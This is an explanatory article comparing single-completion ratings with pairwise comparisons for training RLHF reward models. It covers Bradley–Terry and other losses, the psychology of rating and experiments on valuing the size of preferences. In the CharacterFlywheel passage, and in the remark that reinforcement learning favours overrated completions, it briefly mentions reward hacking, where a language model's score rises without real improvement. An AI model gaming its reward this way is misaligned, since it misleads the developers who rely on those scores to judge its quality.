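# Rating one completion or comparing two when training a reward model

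## Two ways of asking for feedback, and how a reward model learns from each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the process in two stages. Developers first train a separate model, the reward model, to predict, as a number, how well people would judge any piece of text. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers.

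A rater can score a single answer (a completion) or look at several completions to the same prompt and pick the best. Advocates of comparing argue that a single score is weaker evidence because the rater has nothing to measure the completion against, and that this affects small language models and non-experts most when they are the raters. Testing this argument takes care because a reward model learns different things from a score and from a choice.

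### What the rater sees

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". Completion A is "Sunlight is a mix of colours, and air bounces the blue part around more than the rest, so blue reaches you from all over the sky." Completion B is "The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering, which is stronger at short wavelengths." Both are correct, but A suits a child better.

Under single-completion feedback, the rater sees the prompt and only one completion, say A, and gives it a number, commonly from 1 to 5, or labels it good or bad. Someone else may rate B, or the same person may rate it the next day. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer collect the same kind of label from ordinary users.

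In comparative feedback, the rater sees completions A and B together and says which is better and, in many interfaces, by how much. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so the rater has to pick a side. A 2 on such a scale records how the two completions compare, rather than rating either one on its own. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the winner.

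A comparison can also cover more than two completions. Lambert and colleagues recount that early RLHF work on language models had people choose from a batch of four, and that later work moved to pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine completions per prompt. A ranking of K completions contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four completions yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

In side-by-side scoring, a hybrid of the two methods, the rater sees A and B together but gives each its own score, say 4 and 2. The recorded scores look like single ratings, but the rater could compare A with B. Studies that report these scores as "absolute" ratings can therefore mislead readers about how well people rate a completion on its own.

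### What a reward model is for

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that computes one number, the score, from the network's internal state at the end of the completion. Training then adjusts the whole network until the scores fit the labels.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of a trained reward model into three groups. The first is best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n completions to one prompt, say 16, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The second is data filtering, where developers fine-tune the next model only on high-scoring completions. The third is reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores the language model's completions and each training step makes the high-scoring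 ones more likely. Reinforcement learning depends most on the scores, because it trains the language model towards whatever scores highly, including completions that the reward model overrates.

### Three losses on the same two completions

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's output fits the labels, and training changes the model's weights to reduce it. Let x be the prompt, y a completion and r(x, y) the reward model's score. Suppose that partway through training the model gives completion A a score of 2 and completion B a score of 1. The raters have rated A 4 and B 2, labelled A good and B bad, and picked A over B.

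For ratings the usual choice is squared error:

$$L = (r(x,y) - s)^2$$

Here s is the human rating. Completion A contributes (2 − 4)² = 4 and B contributes (1 − 2)² = 1, for an average of 2.5. Training this way produces a regression reward model, whose scores are meant to reproduce the ratings.

Good and bad labels call for the logistic loss, also known as binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\right], \qquad p = \sigma(r(x,y)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r(x,y)}}$$

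The label z is 1 for good and 0 for bad, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability p between 0 and 1. For A, p is 0.88 and the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. For B, p is 0.73 although the label is bad, so the loss is −log(1 − 0.73) = 1.31. The average loss is 0.72, and nearly all of it comes from B because a positive score means the model predicts that the completion is probably good.

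Pairs need a link between scores and choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Lambert derives it in the textbook's chapter on reward models. Give each completion a positive strength, and let the chance that it wins be its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is e raised to the score, A has 7.39 and B has 2.72, and A wins with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Dividing top and bottom by A's strength gives the same thing as a logistic function of the difference in scores, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

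$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\right)$$

The subscripts c and r mark the chosen and the rejected completion. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. A small rise in A's score lowers the loss at a rate of 0.27 per unit, and so does a small fall in B's score. The loss therefore pushes the two scores apart and never pushes them both up or both down.

Developers have adjusted this formula in several ways. The many pairs from one InstructGPT ranking overlap heavily, so OpenAI averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt, which kept the reward model from overfitting to prompts with many completions. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference when raters had a strong preference. With the ratings of 4 and 2 above, the margin could be 2. The loss would then rise from 0.31 to −log σ(1 − 2) = 1.31, and would stay high until the model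 scored A well above B. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

### The level that comparisons leave free

Add any constant k to both scores and the Bradley–Terry loss does not move, because (r(x, A) + k) − (r(x, B) + k) is still r(x, A) − r(x, B). The other two losses do move. The same pair of completions, with the same gap of 1 between them, gives the following averages at three different levels:

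| Score of A | Score of B | Squared error | Logistic loss | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 9.25 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 0.31 |

Squared error is lower for the bottom row, where the scores are close to the ratings. The logistic loss is lower for the top row, where the good completion scores above zero and the bad one below. Judged by the comparison alone, the two rows are equally correct.

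Comparisons determine the order of the completions to a prompt and, given enough raters, the gaps between their scores. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the total loss is lowest at a gap of about 1; if 95 do, at about 2.9. When every rater agrees, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so only the limits of the network and the training run stop the gap from growing.

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. A completion that scores 3 on one prompt may be no better than a completion that scores 1 on another. A real network shares its weights across prompts and will settle on some level for each, but the labels don't test whether that level is right. The chosen completion may also be poor, since raters can correctly prefer the less wrong of two wrong answers, and the loss has no term for both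 being wrong.

How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Picking the best of 16 samples requires only their order within one prompt, which the constant doesn't change. Some reinforcement learning algorithms, including the widely used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtract the average score of a prompt's completions from each completion's score, which cancels the constant. The constant does cause problems when filtering with one cut-off for all prompts, because a cut-off of 2 means something different on each prompt.

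Engineers can set the level by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running average from the rewards. Both steps make the numbers easier to handle, but neither recovers whether a completion was good, because the comparisons never contained that information. Ratings and good/bad labels do contain it, though they also reflect each rater's own idea of what counts as a 4.

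### The question, the loss and the finished model

"Pairwise" can describe the question a rater is asked, the training loss, or a model that takes in two completions at once. A developer can make each of these choices separately.

Meta mixed the two approaches in several ways for its social chat models on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators compared alternative replies in a conversation, and that the team used these comparisons to train two reward models of 70 billion parameters each. One scores a single completion and was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other takes both completions, in random order, and classifies which is better. The team used the single-completion scores for reinforcement learning and both models for evaluation, to guard against reward hacking, in which a language model's score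 rises without the model getting better. The app also logged thumbs-up reactions and whether a user wrote back within ten minutes. Each of these signals concerns one completion, and the team trained classifiers on them with the logistic loss.

Feedback collected in one format can also be converted to the other. The UltraFeedback dataset holds ratings, which its users turn into pairs by matching the highest-rated completion for a prompt with a random lower-rated one. Mathematical solutions come labeled as correct or incorrect, which suits the logistic loss, but a developer can also pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and train with Bradley–Terry. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) does the reverse, using comparisons to train a judge model that scores each completion separately against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Training rewards the judge when it gives the higher score to the completion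 that people preferred.

The finished reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, also scores completions side by side. It takes in two completions, reasons about both in writing, and then outputs a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each and a ranking from 1 to 6 between them. Training penalises the distance between each of these three numbers and its human label, so the model learns from both ratings and comparisons.

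A reward model that scores one completion at a time needs 16 runs to score 16 completions, while one that compares two at a time needs 120 runs to compare every pair. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reduces the 120 comparisons to 16 by arranging the completions in a ring, comparing each only with its neighbours, and averaging the two scores each completion receives. Whether people judge better when they compare is a separate question. A team can collect comparisons from people and still deploy a model that scores one completion at a time, as most teams that use Bradley–Terry do.

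### Two jobs for a small model

There is a similar confusion about small models, which here means models with about ten billion parameters or fewer. A small model can be the judge that supplies labels in place of a person, or the reward model that learns from labels supplied by another source.

The argument about missing reference points applies specifically to the judge's job. An eight-billion-parameter model asked to score a single completion out of five has nothing to compare it with, just like a human rater given the same task. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) gives a model of that size the easier task of comparing an output with a reference answer. The model returns a reward of 1 if the output is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse.

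A small Bradley–Terry reward model also scores one completion at a time when in use, but it has been trained on many comparisons. According to Liu and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2, an open family of models that includes an eight-billion-parameter version, used 26 million preference pairs. Their survey also lists ArmoRM, also with eight billion parameters, which was trained by regression on ratings. If models like these do badly, the cause may be noisy labels or a network too small to learn from good ones, and we cannot determine which by testing small judges.

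The same model can learn from preference data and later provide rewards. *Each Prompt Matters* trained a small judge on a fixed set of preference data, then froze its weights and used it to provide rewards.

### What published pipelines use

Comparisons remain the default for text. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps ratings as secondary data. *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe published in September 2026, takes its rewards from the eight-billion-parameter Skywork model. It warns that Bradley–Terry scores are unbounded and noisy, so a higher score does not always mean a better completion.

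Several recent pipelines have moved to reward models that compare completions directly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares each completion with a fixed reference and uses its estimated chance of winning as the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares every pair of completions to a prompt, using a reward model with 235 billion parameters.

There is less agreement about which format to use for image generation. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) uses regression on absolute human scores by default, after that version produced better-looking pictures in a trial. *Think Before You Score* (2026) uses both formats. It trains the reward model with comparisons and uses single scores for reinforcement learning, where the number of evaluations has to stay low.

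*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the standard method. For tasks that a program cannot check, DeepSeek no longer uses a conventional reward model that outputs a single number. Instead, the language model being trained evaluates completions itself, guided by rubrics, and needs only a small set of human annotations.

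## The case for comparing completions

A rater who gives a completion a 4 makes two judgements, one about the completion and one about what a 4 means. Two raters can agree about the completion and still give it different numbers, because one gives 5s freely and the other rarely does. A rater who compares two completions doesn't have to decide what a 4 means. Advocates of comparing therefore expect choices to depend more on the completions and less on the rater than ratings do, enough to justify the extra reading.

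### The rater's offset

A simple model of a rating makes the argument precise:

$$s = b + aq + e$$

Here s is the score and q is the quality of the completion. The rater's offset b is how much higher or lower this rater scores everything than other raters do. The rater's scale a is how much the score changes when quality rises by one. The noise e is the part of the score that would vary if the same rater judged the same completion again.

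Suppose completion X has a quality of 4 and completion Y a quality of 3, with a scale of 1 and no noise. A strict rater and a lenient rater would score them like this:

| Rater | Offset | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lenient | +1 | 5 | 4 |

If the strict rater happens to receive X and the lenient rater Y, the dataset holds a 3 for X and a 4 for Y. A regression reward model trained on those two numbers learns that Y is better. Either rater, comparing the two, would have picked X. Subtracting one person's impression of Y from the same person's impression of X cancels the offset:

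$$s_X - s_Y = a(q_X - q_Y) + (e_X - e_Y)$$

The scale a remains after the subtraction. It changes the size of the gap but not which completion the rater prefers, so two raters who both prefer X may disagree on whether X is "better" or "much better".

The reversal doesn't depend on picking two extreme raters. Suppose offsets vary between raters with a standard deviation of 1 point, noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and both are normally distributed. Two raters who score one completion each will then put X and Y in the wrong order 26% of the time, compared with 8% for one rater who compares them directly.

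Comparing completions cancels the offset between strict and lenient raters, but it doesn't remove differences in taste. A rater who likes short answers and one who likes thorough answers will still disagree about which completion is better.

### When one rater scores both completions

The example is unfair to ratings because it uses two raters for the scores and only one for the comparison. If one person scored both completions, the strict rater would give X 3 and Y 2, and the lenient rater would give them 5 and 4. Either way, subtracting the scores cancels the rater's offset and leaves X one point ahead, which agrees with the comparison. A developer who has both scores from the same person therefore doesn't need a comparison to remove the offset, and any remaining advantage of comparing must come from something else.

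Comparisons may help because a rater's offset can drift. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the offset only if it stays the same for both. A rater who is generous in the morning (+0.5) and strict by the evening (−1) might score Y at 3.5 in the morning and X at 3 in the evening, even though X is better. Under the assumptions above, an offset that varies between sittings with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the error for a single rater from 8% to 16%. In a comparison, the rater judges both completions in one sitting, so the offset has little time to change. Scoring the two completions back to back would bring much of the same benefit.

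Rounding also loses information. On a five-point scale, completions with qualities of 3.6 and 4.4 both get a 4, although a rater who saw them together might easily pick the better one. The ends of the scale cause a similar loss. The lenient rater in the example would give a completion of quality 5 a score of 6, but the scale stops at 5, so that completion ties with X.

Turning an impression into a number may add noise, and a comparison skips that step. Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied, in various forms, whether people find that step hard.

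### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to build a scale of measurement out of choices alone. He began from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who judges the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes varies from occasion to occasion, and he defined his scale so that each sample's impressions form a normal curve with centre S and spread σ. Whichever sample makes the stronger impression on the day wins. The gap between two samples then follows from how often one beats the other:

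$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

The term x₁₂ is the share of wins converted into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The correlation between the two impressions that one person forms in the same judgement is r.

In the simplest case, where both spreads are equal and r is zero, the gap is 1.41 times x₁₂. Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one turns this case into the Bradley–Terry model. Thurstone recommended the simplest case only for "rather coarse scaling", because it assumes that every sample is equally ambiguous. Completions are unlikely to meet that assumption, since raters' judgments will vary more for an odd but clever answer than for a plain one.

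The correlation r determines whether comparing reduces noise. Thurstone described a judge in a generous mood, who sees a little more merit than usual in both samples. Because the two impressions rise together, r is positive and the mood largely cancels out in the comparison. With both spreads at 1, a win rate of 84% means a gap of 1.41 if r is zero but only 1 if r is 0.5, so the judge who compares can detect a smaller difference. A very fine sample can also make its neighbour look worse than it would alone. This contrast effect makes r negative and exaggerates the gap.

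Thurstone thought that contrast was slight for complex things such as handwriting and children's drawings, and that r could safely be set at zero for them. Completions are probably closer to handwriting than to the lifted weights and grey patches where he expected strong contrast. If r is zero, a comparison is exactly as noisy as the difference between two separate impressions. The law is a good method for turning choices into scores, but on its own it gives no reason to expect a choice to be more accurate than two ratings by the same person.

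Thurstone also stated the law for one person who judges each pair many times. He was willing to extend it to a group whose members each judge a pair once, as long as prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. Reward model datasets usually pool single judgements from many people, and raters who disagree in this way about length or tone would break his condition.

### How many levels people can identify

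Stronger support for comparing comes from experiments in which people identify an item without another to compare it with. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected the early results. In one set of experiments, listeners heard a tone, gave the number they had learned for it, and then heard the correct answer. They made no mistakes with two or three tones and few with four, but they often confused the tones when there were five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, listeners could sort them reliably into only about six classes. The figure was about five for loudness and four for the saltiness of water. Across all the properties Miller reviewed, the average was 6.5 levels and the range was 3 to 15.

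Changing the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 had little effect on the result. A finer scale didn't help either in an experiment where people judged the position of a pointer between two marks. They did equally well whether they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 or only with the positions the experiment used. If the same holds for completions, a 100-point scale will not recover what a five-point scale loses to rounding.

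Miller listed three ways around the limit, and the first was to make relative judgements instead of absolute ones. But his results are compatible with ordinary rating scales. A five-point scale has fewer levels than the 6.5 that people can distinguish on average, and Miller noted that the results fitted psychologists' long use of seven-point scales. The limit matters more when most completions are good, because raters then have only one or two levels for all the strong answers. A comparison can separate two completions that would both get a 5.

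Text also differs from a tone because it has many properties at once. When tones varied in six ways and listeners rated each property separately, they could identify about 150 kinds of sound. Scoring a completion's accuracy, clarity and tone separately may therefore convey more information than a single overall score, without the rater seeing a second completion. Miller admitted he couldn't explain why people with absolute pitch are an exception and can name 50 or 60 pitches.

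*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) attributes the limit to the lack of a lasting memory for absolute sizes. On this account, people judge how far the current item is from the one before and add that difference to the previous answer. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds two steps higher, the listener says 6. Poor hearing or eyesight can't explain the limit, because two neighbouring items that people distinguish almost perfectly when they are the only two in the experiment become much harder to name as part of a larger set.

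The evidence for this account includes people's tendency to make errors that depend on the order of the items. They answer as if the current item were closer to the previous one than it really is, and they make smaller errors in the opposite direction relative to items further back. Order also matters when people only sort items into categories, though the error need not run in the same direction. Stewart, Brown and Chater found strong effects of preceding items on categorization in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, so simple good/bad labels may also depend on order.

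If raters of text work this way, a single rating is also a comparison with whatever the rater read last. A completion that follows an excellent one would tend to score too high. The dataset usually doesn't record what the rater read before, so nobody can correct for this. A deliberate comparison does record the reference point. This is a better argument for comparing than the offset, because it applies even when the same person scores both completions.

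Psychologists still dispute the explanation. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the relative account predicts people's answers well but not their response times. They also found that accuracy rises after a large jump between items, which they said the account could not predict without losing its other successes. In a reply, *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, Stewart showed that the account does predict the rise when fitted to individual trials, though it underestimates its size. Two later experiments, reported in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, produced further evidence against the relative account. Chandrasekaran (2019) described opinion as still divided between those who believe people have direct access to absolute size and those who believe people store only comparisons.

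For rating completions, the cause of the errors matters less than the errors themselves, which appear in experiment after experiment. A larger doubt is whether results on tones and line lengths apply to paragraphs. Readers judge a completion against its prompt and what they know of the subject, but listeners have nothing similar to judge a tone against. However, listeners in these experiments were usually told the right answer after every trial, and few people who rate completions get that help.

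### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Offsets, drift and rounding make ratings less precise. Hsee (1996) identified a different problem in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*: people who judge things in isolation give weight to the wrong qualities.

Hsee asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary tended to offer more. This preference for the smaller dictionary was weak on its own, but the shift in relative offers between seeing both dictionaries and seeing only one was large and statistically significant.

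Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see a dictionary alone therefore price it mostly by its cover, but seeing another helps them judge its number of entries. He found the same reversal with two job candidates, one with high grades and ten programs written in a particular computer language, the other with lower grades and seventy programs. Students relied on grades when they saw one candidate but leaned towards experience when they saw both. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) later reviewed many such reversals and argued that the same hypothesis explains them.

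Raters can miss a flaw in a single completion that they would notice when comparing two. Suppose a completion describes a medicine fluently and politely but leaves out a serious side effect. A rater who sees it alone may not notice the omission, but it is obvious beside a clumsier completion that includes the side effect. Single ratings would then favour polish over completeness. If most raters miss the omission, collecting more ratings won't help, and neither will subtracting one of a rater's scores from another. The offset model has no term for this error because it assumes that the rater perceives the same quality whether or not another completion is present.

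Small flaws can outweigh real advantages when people judge things separately. In Hsee (1998), people who each saw one set of dishes put a higher value on 24 intact dishes than on the same 24 plus seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Raters who see one completion at a time might likewise score a long, useful completion with one clumsy sentence below a shorter one.

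People can also judge an unfamiliar attribute without a second option if they know its usual range. In another study, Hsee asked 202 students to price CD changers that differed in sound distortion and in how many discs they held. Few students knew whether 0.003% distortion was good, and their preferences reversed between joint and separate judgement. He then told some students that most machines ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. The reversal vanished in that group, which preferred the machine with better sound whether they saw one or both. These experiments therefore support giving raters some reference point more than they support comparison in particular.

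### Differences that only matter side by side

Hsee's later work contains a warning about comparing. In Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and rated how happy they would feel, from 1 to 9, at different sales figures. Some students considered all four figures together, and others considered only one:

| Copies sold | Happiness, judged together | Happiness, judged alone |
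|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the sales figures expected selling 240 copies to make them far happier than selling 80, while students who saw only one figure were about equally happy with any number above zero. Comparing also shrank the difference in happiness between selling no copies and selling 80, which was the difference that mattered most to students who saw only one figure.

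A further study gave some students a real choice between recalling a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of these students, 65% chose to recall the failure and eat the larger chocolate. Among students who were assigned one option, those who recalled a success and ate the smaller chocolate were much happier. The size of the chocolate stood out to people who saw both but had no measurable effect on those who ate only one.

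The evidence for this effect has partly held up. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments and reproduced the book result. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed.

Most people who use a chatbot read one completion at a time. A rater comparing two may choose the one with an extra example or neater headings, even though a user who saw either alone would be equally satisfied. Training can then enlarge this difference, because the Bradley–Terry loss sets the gap between two scores by how many raters agree. A reward model learns the same gap when 95 raters in 100 prefer neater headings as when 95 in 100 prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, so it rewards the language model equally for either improvement.

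Which kind of judgement is better depends on what developers want to measure, and much of the disagreement between the two sides comes from that choice. Rating a completion on its own is closer to the user's experience, so it suits developers who want to know how satisfied a user will feel. Comparing two completions is more likely to expose omissions and errors that a user can't detect. If developers care about those flaws, a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that a completion was good.

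### Why novices and small models should lose most

An experienced rater can judge a completion on its own because they remember others. Hsee suggested that a quality is hard to judge in isolation when the judge doesn't know its range. Someone who has read 500 explanations of why the sky is blue knows what a typical one looks like, while someone reading their first has only a vague idea of what to expect.

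Comparing completions should improve non-expert raters' accuracy more than experts'. The extra gain should shrink as novices read more completions, or once someone tells them what good and bad ones look like. It should also be small for qualities that everyone already knows how to judge. Hsee and Zhang found that joint and separate judgements were nearly identical when they replaced book sales with grades from A to D, which students know well. They also cite earlier research in which experts' preferences were more stable across situations than novices'.

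Work on identification supports the prediction in part. Stewart and Matthews, in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, point out that judging each item against the last is enough when the categories are evenly spaced. When the spacing is uneven, people also need long-term knowledge of where the categories lie. The step from a rating of 4 to a 5 may be much larger than the step from a 2 to a 3, and a novice has had little chance to learn that. Stewart and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people's answers shifted further towards the previous line when the lines were dimmer and shown more briefly. Novices find completions harder to judge, so the previous completion may influence them more.

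There are also reasons for doubt. In most of the identification experiments that Stewart and colleagues review, even long practice brought only small gains, which suggests that experts may keep much of the novice's weakness. Also, a second completion gives the rater a reference point but no knowledge of the subject. A novice who can't tell a correct dose from a dangerous one won't learn the difference by seeing both. Comparison should therefore help novices who lack a sense of the usual range, but not those who lack the facts.

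None of these psychologists studied language models, and parts of the argument don't transfer well. A single judge model with a fixed prompt applies the same offset to every completion, so scores don't vary with the strictness of the rater. The model normally rates each completion without any record of the last, so one completion can't affect the rating of the next. The offset argument applies only when a developer mixes scores from several judges or prompts.

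Rounding can be extreme in a small model, which may have a poor sense of how completions vary and may give most of them the same familiar score. Suppose it gives a 4 to 80% of completions, a 3 to 10% and a 5 to 10%. Two completions picked at random will then tie 66% of the time, and the scores won't show which is better. Small models should therefore produce more ties than large ones and gain more from having to choose between two completions.

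That gain depends on why the scores bunch together. If the model can distinguish the completions but can't place them on a scale, asking it to compare them will recover the difference. If it can't distinguish them, a forced choice makes it guess where it would have given a tie, and the guess looks like a real preference in the training data. A fair test would give the same small model the same pairs in both formats, with the correct order known in advance, and count each tied score as half right. Guesses would then score no better than ties on average, so any improvement would have to come from differences that the single scores had hidden.

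## The case for rating completions one at a time

When a rater picks the less wrong of two wrong answers, the dataset records only which answer won. Someone rating the answers separately could have given both a low score. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) make this complaint about training simulated robots, where a person who can only compare cannot report that "A is better than B, but they're both bad".

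A comparison also doesn't show how much the difference between two completions matters. Training on thousands of prompts usually makes a model better on some and worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples through one training run on comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. A developer who knows only which completion won each comparison can't judge whether the improvements outweigh the declines.

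Comparisons therefore don't show whether either completion is any good, or how much better one is than the other. Single ratings seem to provide both kinds of information, but the arguments for needing each are different.

### Two models and the same comparisons

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons between completions to the same prompt can always find the model a developer likes best. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for a safe dose of a medicine and the other for a limerick. Model 1 gets the dose right but writes a dull limerick, while Model 2 gets the dose wrong but writes a funny one.

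Ana runs a health service and Ben runs a comedy app whose users rarely ask about medicine. Both prefer the correct dose and the funny limerick, but they value the improvements differently:

| | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose instead of wrong dose | 10 | 1 |
| Funny limerick instead of dull one | 1 | 3 |
| Better model overall | Model 1, by 9 | Model 2, by 2 |

Ana and Ben would answer every comparison the same way, so their datasets would be identical. Training on either dataset would produce the same model, which would be wrong for at least one of them. Collecting more comparisons of this kind wouldn't help, because Ana and Ben would agree on those too.

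The theorem shows that comparisons can lead to the wrong model in the worst case, but not how often they do. Comparisons will find the right model whenever a single model wins on every prompt.

It also supports ordinary ratings less than it first appears to. A five-point scale usually measures how well a completion answers its own prompt, so Ana and Ben might both give the correct dose a 5 and the wrong one a 1, and the limericks a 4 and a 2. Their ratings would then also be identical, and would favour Model 1 for both of them. Relatedly, Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales because a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1.

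The developer can also choose between the models without knowing the absolute level of any score. Adding 50 to the value of both medical answers adds 50 to both models' scores and leaves Ana's difference at 9. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that two sets of scores express the same preference over models if one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant that can differ for each prompt. The developer needs the sizes of the gaps between completions, on the same scale for every prompt, and a rater who sees both completions can supply those.

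### Whether disagreement reveals the size of a gap

Defenders of comparisons can reply that the rate at which raters disagree shows the size of the gap between two completions, since Bradley–Terry treats a higher win rate as a wider gap. If this is right, the theorem does not apply in practice, because it assumes each preference is fixed and leaves out the information in raters' inconsistency.

The reply assumes that judgements are equally noisy for every pair. To see why, let τ be the amount of noise in a judgement, in the same units as quality:

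$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\tau}\right)$$

The win rate depends on the gap divided by the noise. Bradley–Terry sets τ to 1 for every pair and reads the result as the gap itself. That goes wrong when a trivial difference is easy to see and an important one is hard to see:

| Difference | True gap | Noise (τ) | Win rate | Gap that Bradley–Terry infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
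| Spelling mistake | 0.2 | 0.05 | 98% | 4 |
| Dangerous dose | 10 | 5 | 88% | 2 |

Almost everyone notices a spelling mistake, but some raters don't know which dose is dangerous. The gap inferred from win rates is therefore twice as large for the spelling mistake as for the dangerous dose, although the true gap is 50 times smaller. Thurstone warned of the same problem when he recommended the equal-noise version of his law only for coarse scaling. Whitfill and Slocum give a similar example in which nearly every rater spots both the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice, so the two win rates and the inferred gaps are about equal.

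Differences in taste cause another error. If 60% of people like formal answers and 40% strongly dislike them, the win rate makes the gap look small, even though the choice matters a great deal to everyone.

Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so nobody can observe how often raters would disagree about that pair. This objection is weaker, since a reward model can learn from many similar pairs. Whitfill and Slocum also report that the values people put on improvements don't follow the logistic curve that they say Bradley–Terry implies. This finding doesn't count against Bradley–Terry, which assumes a logistic curve for the chance of choosing one completion over another in a given pair but doesn't restrict how the gaps in value vary from pair to pair.

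### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured gaps directly by asking people how much they would pay to get the better completion instead of the worse one. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged over 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They saw both completions, chose the one they preferred and entered an amount. The payments were hypothetical, and some labellers gave amounts relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

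The labellers said that giving the amount by which one completion was better took roughly 6–10% longer than comparing alone. One labeller valued a proper list of data structures at 6.34 more than a completion that read only "#NAME?", while two adequate answers about the nuclear family differed by just 0.13. Labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small shared set. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation puts generous and frugal labellers on a similar scale.

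A reward model can learn from the amount w by squared error on the difference between two scores:

$$L = \left(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - w\right)^2$$

Whitfill and Slocum mostly tested a version that needs no reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself, scoring each completion by how much more likely the model has become to write it. Their variant, CDPO, replaces that loss with the squared error above.

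Their first experiment comes closest to the theorem. Labellers compared completions to three prompts, gave an amount for each difference, and then said which of two models they preferred across all three prompts. CDPO favoured the model they preferred (or one they liked equally) in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Using the size of the differences clearly helped, though comparisons alone were usually enough.

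The second experiment used an existing reward model to generate the labels. CDPO received the exact difference between two scores, while DPO received only the winner. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. These labels contained no human error, so the result shows how much score differences help when they are measured perfectly.

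With the human amounts, the advantage was smaller:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred completion | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

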